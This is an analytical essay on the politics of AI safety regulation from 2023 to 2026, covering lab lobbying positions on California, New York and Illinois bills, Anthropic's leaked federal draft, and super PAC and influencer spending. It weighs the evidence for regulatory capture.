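| California SB 1047, 2024 | Sponsored it | Against | Asked for changes, then cautiously for | Google and Meta against | Vetoed |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Against | Wanted relief from state laws | Against | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly for | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
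| California SB 53, 2025 | Sponsored it | Wanted federal or EU compliance to count instead | For | Industry associations against | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | For | Praised it after the governor signed a weaker version | Clark criticised it, then the company praised the weaker version | Industry associations against | Enacted |

### From licensing to SB 1047

OpenAI and the campaigners for licensing came closest to a common position in 2023. Altman asked the Senate to require licences a few weeks after RAND's Jeff Alstott had privately circulated a licensing plan of his own, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed licensing nine days after the hearing. But Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, and had argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. So OpenAI was asking for licences on future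 models while resisting rules for those it already sold, much as the academic critics had warned.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test because companies had to respond to a full legal text. Its sponsors included Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. In California, sponsors usually help write a bill and campaign for it. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million for general support in 2022 and 2023. A donor with Anthropic shares had therefore helped fund the parent organisation of a group behind the strictest AI safety bill any American legislature had passed.

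OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should handle the risks it covered instead. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI was a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI. Both positions are the opposite of what we would expect if incumbents wanted strict rules and challengers feared them. Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time, so he may have had reasons that had little to do with the bill's merits.

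Anthropic changed its position over the summer of 2024. In July it wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted California to hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred, and to drop a proposed new agency. Wiener accepted many of these changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain.

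Amodei gave his account of these months in a long post on X in December 2026, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published in translation as *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that Anthropic, with 500 staff, did not count as large. For several weeks he spent hours a day on the bill, drafting alternative versions and trying to get other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks he nearly succeeded, but the other companies found even the amended bill too strict. He also recalled that an investor had made Mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

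During those weeks Amodei read some of the economics of regulatory capture. He concluded that capture happens in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation made almost no sense. He is hardly a neutral judge, and he was writing two years later. But the 2024 letters support the outline of his account, including the part least convenient for him, that Anthropic got the bill weakened before supporting it.

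Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. That limit protected start-ups, but he objected that it could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller models might be just as dangerous.

There was one possible bootlegger outside the labs in this fight. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools, and critics pointed out that it might profit from the bill's requirements. Hendrycks announced in July 2024 that he was giving up his shares. The complaint about a conflict of interest was fair, but it concerned a small supplier that might have sold services to OpenAI, not a lab trying to keep out competitors.

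### The state laws of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to keep the ban. The safety groups opposed it, as did Amodei in the *New York Times*. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July.

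Here one lab, Anthropic, clearly did want the same thing as the safety groups. A critic who says Anthropic defended state laws because they hurt its smaller competitors would have to explain why OpenAI and Google, which would have enjoyed the same protection, wanted to get rid of those laws.

Encode and other advocacy groups then sponsored SB 53, the California law that requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California accept a developer's compliance with European or federal arrangements in place of its own rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. Amodei says that Anthropic had contributed an earlier, stronger draft, but that the bill's authors had to compromise until at least one other large AI company would be neutral.

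If he is right, companies that never endorsed SB 53 had considerable control over how strict it could be, and used it to make the bill milder. Daniel Carpenter calls this "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens its regulation instead of using it against newcomers. The big labs' lobbying in Sacramento, which the safety groups opposed, more plausibly fits this description than Stigler's control over entry.

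Anthropic and the groups disagreed about New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, after the legislature had passed it, Clark said Anthropic had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad and that multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical breaches could be a real risk to smaller companies. Assemblyman Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, replied that he had drafted it to exclude small companies. Clark may have been sincere, or he may have cited small companies because it was convenient, as large companies often do. Either way, he was using the investors' objection against a bill that safety groups supported. OpenAI and Anthropic praised the law in December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53.

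### OpenAI's subpoena to Encode

In August 2025, while the California legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which then had three full-time staff. Calvin had worked on SB 1047 for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. He described the visit publicly in October and said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

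OpenAI issued the subpoena in its lawsuit with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, and Kwon said this had raised reasonable questions about who was funding Encode. He added that subpoenas were normal in a lawsuit. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the case to intimidate its critics. OpenAI also sent subpoenas to several other non-profits. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and he thought that saying so put his career at some risk.

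OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, since a competitor secretly paying for opposition to its restructuring would have been relevant to the case. It had much less reason to ask for an advocate's messages to legislators. Its suspicion that a rival lab's owner was the hidden donor was a version of the capture charge. The episode is strong evidence that OpenAI did not regard Encode as an ally. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which was supporting the same bill as Encode that summer.

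### Audits in Illinois and Massachusetts

In 2026 the two leading labs became more willing to accept outside checks. In June, Anthropic published a framework for mandatory testing of advanced models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the framework would bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

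Illinois then passed SB 315, which requires outside safety audits of AI models, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill before the legislature voted (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Of the laws passed so far, this one fits the critics' prediction best, because two leading incumbents openly supported a costly new requirement. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing the law and considers it the strongest AI safety law in the country.

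The agreement did not extend to a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic took a different side from the other two companies. OpenAI was willing to accept audits in Illinois, so it probably objected more to the details of the Massachusetts bill than to the idea of outside checks.

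Anthropic could still gain from a rule that its large competitors dislike. METR's evaluators have been working inside Anthropic since October, so a law requiring every company to admit evaluators would burden it less than a lab starting from nothing. A former congressional staffer described this motive to Wei and colleagues: a company wants the law to require what it already does. However, the law would hurt OpenAI and Google more than start-ups, and neither needs protection from Anthropic by the antitrust standards that critics usually apply to small entrants.

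### What was in Anthropic's draft federal bill?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Until then, people had to rely mostly on essays and general proposals to learn what Anthropic would ask of the federal government. Now they could compare the draft's clauses with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress.

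The government could have blocked a model's release or use only in narrow circumstances, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger had to meet all of these conditions:

- It was foreseeable and imminent.
- It involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

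The numbers came from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for, whereas the draft used them to limit when the government could step in. Suppose testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knew of anyone trying to make one. The developer would have to plan for that risk under SB 53. Under the draft, its lawyers could argue that the model should stay on sale because the risk was foreseeable but not yet imminent.

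The Commerce Department would have had to take its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could have suspended a model. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explained that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

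Outside evaluators would have checked the labs' models, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. They would only have had to register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires a licence. A lab could have paid its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have had to report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

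The rule on fees would not have removed evaluators' main incentive to go easy on labs. An evaluator who criticised a lab would still get that year's fee, but the lab could hire a more lenient one the next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. A licensing body can counter this by withdrawing the licences of evaluators who do poor work, but the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators, either at the outset or later.

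The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim pointed out that the FRONTIER Act handles most of this similarly, and would also displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The main difference was that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably have made it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law.

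### The reaction from safety advocates

Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern about safety, and that its bill could prevent stronger regulation for years. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, argued that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the standards.

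Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was similarly mixed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), but concluded that passing the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

Hashim's article accused Anthropic of putting business before safety, and it appeared in Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving largely funds. If the donors expected their grantees to protect the company, this article did the opposite.

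David Sacks attacked the same draft from the opposite side, because he thought its compute threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He and the safety groups could both be right, since a bill can impose paperwork on too many companies while doing too little to stop the few that might build something dangerous. A large lab might be content with such a bill.

### Anthropic's replies

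Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement. Cimino said congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's June framework would look like as legislation, and the company had prepared the draft for a few of them. He said it did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the preemption clause to make clear that states could keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

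He defended the court's role as a safeguard against abuse. Anthropic wanted judges to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but thought the power to halt a model was serious enough to require a meaningful legal standard. He accepted that the standard could not be so high that nobody ever used the power, and said it was probably time to revisit the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds.

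Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison failed because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, and because American workplace law is tougher than the draft, since a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. The developer would still get a hearing, but the model would be unavailable until then.

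Anthropic had recent reasons to distrust official discretion. The government had put export controls on its Mythos and Fable models earlier in 2026 and lifted them after the company added safeguards. Mowshowitz called the way officials had stopped Fable 5 terrible and ad hoc, and agreed that the law needed a formal procedure. Hashim likewise thought Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself after being targeted by a capricious administration. That motive explains the court clause without assuming a plan to shut out competitors. But the most exposed company may not be the best one to write a law on when governments can stop it.

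Amodei set out a tougher position on 30 November, in his second essay on pacing the frontier. He offered five principles as an early outline for legislation, and several differ markedly from the leaked draft.

| Issue | Leaked draft, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
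| Access to the lab | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Evaluators with roughly the access of employees |
| Stopping a model | Commerce must persuade a court that mass harm is imminent | Government can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable, through a defined process |
| State laws | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Federal law mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas |
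| AI used to improve AI | Some provisions on automated research | A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much better model can help build its successors |

Amodei also wrote that a company should not escape liability for harm just by complying with AI legislation, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That partly answers Erick Erickson's complaint that Amodei preferred audits because liability would cost Anthropic money.

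Amodei discussed the leak in a December post on X, replying to an advocate who doubted that Anthropic would support strong legislation. He took responsibility for the mistakes of making the text look like a complete bill and drafting the preemption clause too broadly. He wrote that he had not read the text because it was not a serious attempt to get a bill passed. For a real bill, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks with legislators in Washington. Congressional staff who received the draft could not have known that he saw it this way, and a lobbyist's text can end up in law even if the sponsoring company's chief executive has not read it.

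He defended the role of the courts by arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models does not have to follow a rigorous process and may end up approving them too easily, whereas an agency that has to justify itself to a judge will do more careful work. He asked advocates not to dismiss such views as self-interest, saying that Anthropic knows from experience how rules affect the training and release of models. This is a reasonable argument for making officials give reasons, but it does not justify having the judge weigh the developer's losses and not the danger to the public, or keeping the model in use until the judge decides.

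The AI Futures Project, a safety group that forecasts AI progress, welcomed much of Amodei's November essay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supported risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and the government's power to block a model. But the group wanted to pause AI research, which is Anthropic's main work, as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei called such a pause infeasible and undesirable. Both want the United States to coordinate with China on safety, though the group thought Amodei's essay gave this too little weight. The group also estimated that a 60 to 90 day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and asked for a longer one.

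### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

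An organisation that had received millions from Open Philanthropy published the statement on a particularly bad day for Anthropic's investors, even though the non-profit holding Moskovitz and Tuna's shares stood to lose tens of millions of dollars for every 1 per cent it took off the price. But the large general grants were several years old by then, so the statement is weak evidence of how freely a group speaks while waiting for a renewal.

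Hendrycks also advised a competitor, Musk's xAI, for a nominal salary, so a suspicious reader could see the statement as another case of people tied to one lab attacking a different lab. But the signatories had no common policy to promote, since some want much stricter laws and others want almost none, and the statement was about Anthropic's conduct rather than any particular bill.

### Could the conflict still help the labs?

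The record makes a coordinated scheme between the labs and the funded groups very unlikely. People in such a scheme do not usually subpoena each other, or attack a partner the day before it sells shares. The disputes also affected real bills. OpenAI worked against SB 1047 while safety groups were trying to pass it, and the groups' anger in October pushed Anthropic to promise changes to its own draft.

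The groups could more plausibly help the labs by accident. If safety advocates persuaded ten states to pass ten different laws, some of them strict, the labs would have a good reason to ask Congress for one national law. They could offer to accept mild duties if Congress overrode the state laws. If legislators who wanted to show that they had done something about AI agreed, the advocates would have created the pressure for a law whose contents the companies mostly decided.

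American carmakers did something like this in the 1960s. *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, 1985) describes how the industry resisted federal pollution limits until California and other states began to set their own. Carmakers then supported federal rules that would protect them from differing state standards. A 1967 law stopped every state except California from regulating emissions from new cars. But this bargain did not protect the industry for long, because Congress passed a far stricter Clean Air Act in 1970.

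Anthropic's leaked draft resembles the first half of that story. It would have replaced state laws with a federal system that had weak evaluators and a blocking power officials could seldom use. But this benefit differs from the one the investors describe. A mild federal law that displaces strict state ones relieves small developers as well as large ones, unless its threshold is badly drawn. The public might lose some protection, and if the companies had deliberately brought this about, it would be a form of capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Even so, such a law would do little to keep a challenger out of the market.

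The accidental version also depends on the safety groups accepting a weak bargain, or being unable to stop it. They loudly rejected Anthropic's draft, and the company began to revise it within four days. But the FRONTIER Act, which many of them preferred to Anthropic's draft, would also displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. It offers licensed evaluators in exchange. Whether that is a good trade depends on how strictly the government licenses them and whether Congress keeps the law up to date once the states can no longer act.

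## Who funds the opposition to these rules?

Most of the money comes from technology companies and their investors. In 2024 Brendan Bordelon of Politico described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign against strict AI safety rules. IBM and Meta led it, and the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch took part. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

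Some legislators began to sound less worried. Representative Ted Lieu had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, but he later wanted to know exactly what harm a law was supposed to prevent. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. Senator Todd Young, whose office had hosted a Horizon fellow, said people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models.

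This evidence of influence has the same weakness as the evidence about the fellows. Lobbyists talked to legislators who later agreed with them, but the legislators may have reached those views on their own, and Lieu's question was sensible. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act two years later, so if IBM persuaded him of anything, it was to oppose licensing, not regulation in general.

### Lobbying in Washington

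Companies have to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry. Amazon spent $17.9 million, Alphabet $13.1 million, Microsoft $9.4 million and Nvidia $4.9 million.

The labs that critics accuse of capture spend much less on lobbying, though their budgets are growing quickly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). From July to September, Meta spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs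 talk antitrust*, 2026), while OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).

These sums cover everything a company lobbies about, and Meta and Amazon lobby Congress on many issues besides AI, so we can't treat the total as the budget against regulation. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) gives a narrower figure of almost $130 million for AI-related work by Washington lobbyists in 2025. But that figure also includes lobbying for regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists, for example, discussed export controls and AI safety standards.

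The safety groups' lobbying is small compared with industry's. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025, and that the vast majority represented corporate interests. Encode, which helped sponsor California's SB 53, had three full-time staff in summer 2025.

Comparing only lobbying understates the donors' influence, because they mostly fund research and fellowships, which don't appear in lobbying reports. Open Philanthropy had granted the think tank CSET $97 million by 2021. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia together spent about $72 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Companies also fund research and fellowships, as they did for the AAAS fellows in the Senate, so a full comparison would have to include that spending on both sides.

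### The 2026 elections

Election money is easier to sort by side. Most of it went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network in favour of light regulation, started in August 2025 and wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

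Its main opponent is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. A non-profit called Public First Action runs alongside three political committees, one for each party and one for both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the non-profit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026. Non-profits of this type don't have to name their donors, so the public doesn't know where much of that money came from.

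Anthropic (2026) did identify itself as a donor, announcing on 12 February 2026 that it was giving Public First Action $20 million and on 21 July that it was giving another $20 million. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". It hadn't mentioned this condition in February, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported the first gift as support for a group that was backing candidates.

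A week after the first gift, Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, run for Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). If the group kept to Anthropic's condition, none of the company's money paid for this. But such a condition may make little practical difference. Suppose a group with $20 million plans to spend half on education and half on elections, and a company gives it another $10 million for education only. The group can keep its education budget the same, move all its own money into elections, and so double its election budget without breaking its promise. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million himself.

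| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light rules, one national law | Stronger safeguards |
| Funds it claimed | $125 million by February 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, $25 million each | Anthropic, $40 million to the non-profit |
| Spending on Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
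| Results in November | Lost all three competitive races it chose | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |

The claimed funds are a poor guide to election spending. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported Leading the Future's figure of $125 million in February. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and had a little over $20 million left. The network had told reporters to expect a second gift of $25 million from the Brockmans, but they never gave it.

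By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs that wanted lighter rules had reported spending $27.9 million for or against federal candidates, compared with $44.4 million by those that wanted stronger rules (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*).

The $44.4 million combines money from safety committees such as Public First's with money from populist ones that have different backers, so it should not all be described as effective altruist money. Among the populists, Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and teachers' unions, and two Democratic operatives lead Tomorrow Together. According to Gage, the populists think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by October, partly for a non-profit, and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending, so the populists probably account for at most about a third of the total.

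The $27.9 million is almost certainly too low, since Leading the Future alone had passed it by mid-October. Gage notes that press reports put the network's spending on a South Carolina Senate race at $4.8 million, compared with $3.2 million in the federal records she used. Stan cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that counted $79 million from all AI super PACs, about $7 million more than Gage's combined total. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) later put cryptocurrency and AI spending at $250 million, including $170 million for crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

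Even if the side that wanted lighter rules spent all of the missing $7 million, its total would be about $35 million. The committees in favour of regulation therefore spent between 28 and 59 per cent more on federal elections. Post-election reports, due on 3 December, may change the exact figures. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported $48 million for the safety side by mid-October, but that count also included donations from individuals.

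This contradicts a common complaint among safety advocates. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". His claim was more accurate about lobbying than about elections.

Spending on state elections could change this comparison, because federal records don't cover it. Sludge reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own super PACs, which aren't among the committees Gage describes. If Meta spent that much, it would be more than all the pro-regulation committees on Gage's list had spent combined.

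Neither side can show that its money accomplished much. Bores lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, a swing that would have helped the Democrats Public First supported and hurt Republicans regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

### Two labs on opposite sides

Brockman, the president of OpenAI, a leading lab, was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light rules. His donation contradicts the simple version of the capture charge, which predicts that leading labs will pay for regulation and their smaller rivals will pay to stop it. By Gage's account, the people behind Leading the Future believe that regulation entrenches incumbents. If they're right, Brockman spent $25 million promoting a policy that would help OpenAI's competitors.

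He said he gave the money in a personal capacity, and OpenAI announced that no outside political group spoke for it. But Hashim and Irwin report that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped found Leading the Future, and Sledge writes that OpenAI's investors also helped fund the group. These people presumably expected to gain more from a mild national law than from a barrier against start-ups. Seeking such a law could still be what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, but it would be nearly the opposite of what Andreessen alleged in 2023.

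Some OpenAI employees saw the donation by Greg Brockman, the company's president, as an attempt by its leaders to block regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Brockman told employees in June that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. In July, a group of employees, whose pay depends on the same lab as Brockman's, said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, which is on the opposite side of the argument.

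Anthropic's donations are awkward for those who defend the safety groups. Before 2026, critics had to point to indirect ties to the labs, such as Dustin Moskovitz's shares or Holden Karnofsky's marriage. Now Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First Action, a major group campaigning for AI safeguards. It has given $40 million, more than 11 times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. METR, by contrast, refuses money from AI companies.

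Anthropic said in February that the policies it was paying to promote weren't for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers, and said transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. That is broadly how SB 53 and the RAISE Act work. But the group's agenda also includes export controls on AI chips, which would hold back Anthropic's competitors in China.

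Public First's biggest beneficiary was Bores, and it also gave at least $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Both men had wanted stricter laws than Anthropic did. Anthropic may have paid for a campaign it doesn't fully control, or it may think strict legislators are useful allies when the alternative is no federal law.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) makes less of a distinction between the two labs. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms, including Anthropic's money and Brockman's. It argues that any industry with so much at stake will drown out ordinary voters. The group campaigns for limits on political spending, so it has its own reason to treat the two alike. Its objection would apply to a lab's spending whether the law it supported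 was good or bad.

### The online campaign against safety advocates

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X that received more than 173 million views. Weeks of news coverage about AI risks followed, and so did a wave of posts attacking safety advocates. The attackers accused them of belonging to a "doomer cult", working for the left and helping OpenAI and Anthropic entrench their power.

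In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting these attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including criticism of METR and the argument that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. All nine became much more common right after Coxon's resignation. Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, is a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, so it had an interest in finding that the critics were paid.

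Many of the busiest accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, the White House or political groups close to the industry. Others had no known industry ties. A few were on the left and saw warnings about AI as industry hype.

The study shows that people with a financial or political stake helped spread the attacks. It can't show that they coordinated, since a dramatic resignation would make unpaid critics post more too, and an employee of a venture firm may believe what he writes. Johnston also searched only for attacks on safety advocates. A similar search for posts supporting Coxon might have found just as many accounts with ties to safety groups and their donors.

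Model Republic had stronger evidence in November. Its article *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* examined the links that influencers shared on X. Many passed through an intermediate web address before reaching the linked article, with a code identifying the influencer and the campaign. Some of the final addresses named Urban Legend, a marketing company, as the source of the visit. According to an archived copy of its terms, Urban Legend pays influencers for results such as clicks.

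The researcher Philip Dowdell found more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns. Few disclosed any payment. One post that did was an advertisement for Build American AI, a non-profit connected to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks.

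For most of the campaigns, Dowdell could identify the marketing company but not the client. He didn't have contracts or payment records, and Urban Legend declined to comment. The campaigns' messages also varied. Several attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", some promoted Nvidia's chip sales to China, and three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI. Even so, undisclosed payment is a more serious fault than the one the Washington Examiner found at the Tarbell Center, where reporters could look up the donors and fellows.

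### Does an accuser's interest matter?

Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups and have put $50 million into electing candidates who want light rules. Yann LeCun worked for the company with the largest lobbying budget in America. Andrew Ng has sat on Amazon's board only since 2024, so his seat can't explain why he made the charge in 2023. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so the seat might now give him a reason to say less.

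Interests like these matter more when we have to take the accuser's word. Suppose a builder complains that a city's new safety code requires a type of pipe that only one rival sells. He wants the rival's customers and may well exaggerate, but anyone can read the code and see which pipes it allows. If he also says the rival bribed an inspector and offers no proof, we should be much more doubtful, because the accusation would be useful to him even if it were false.

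Sacks made both kinds of claim about Anthropic. He warned that the company's draft bill had a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which people could check against the text. He also claimed that Anthropic frightens people as a strategy. That claim is about its executives' private intentions, and his own connections are a good reason to ask for more evidence of it. His interest may even have made him read the bill more carefully, since investors who dislike a rule are likely to look for its faults.

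The Midas Project should be treated the same way. It would like its opponents to seem paid for their views, but it published the data behind the influencer study, so anyone, including Andreessen Horowitz, can check the links.
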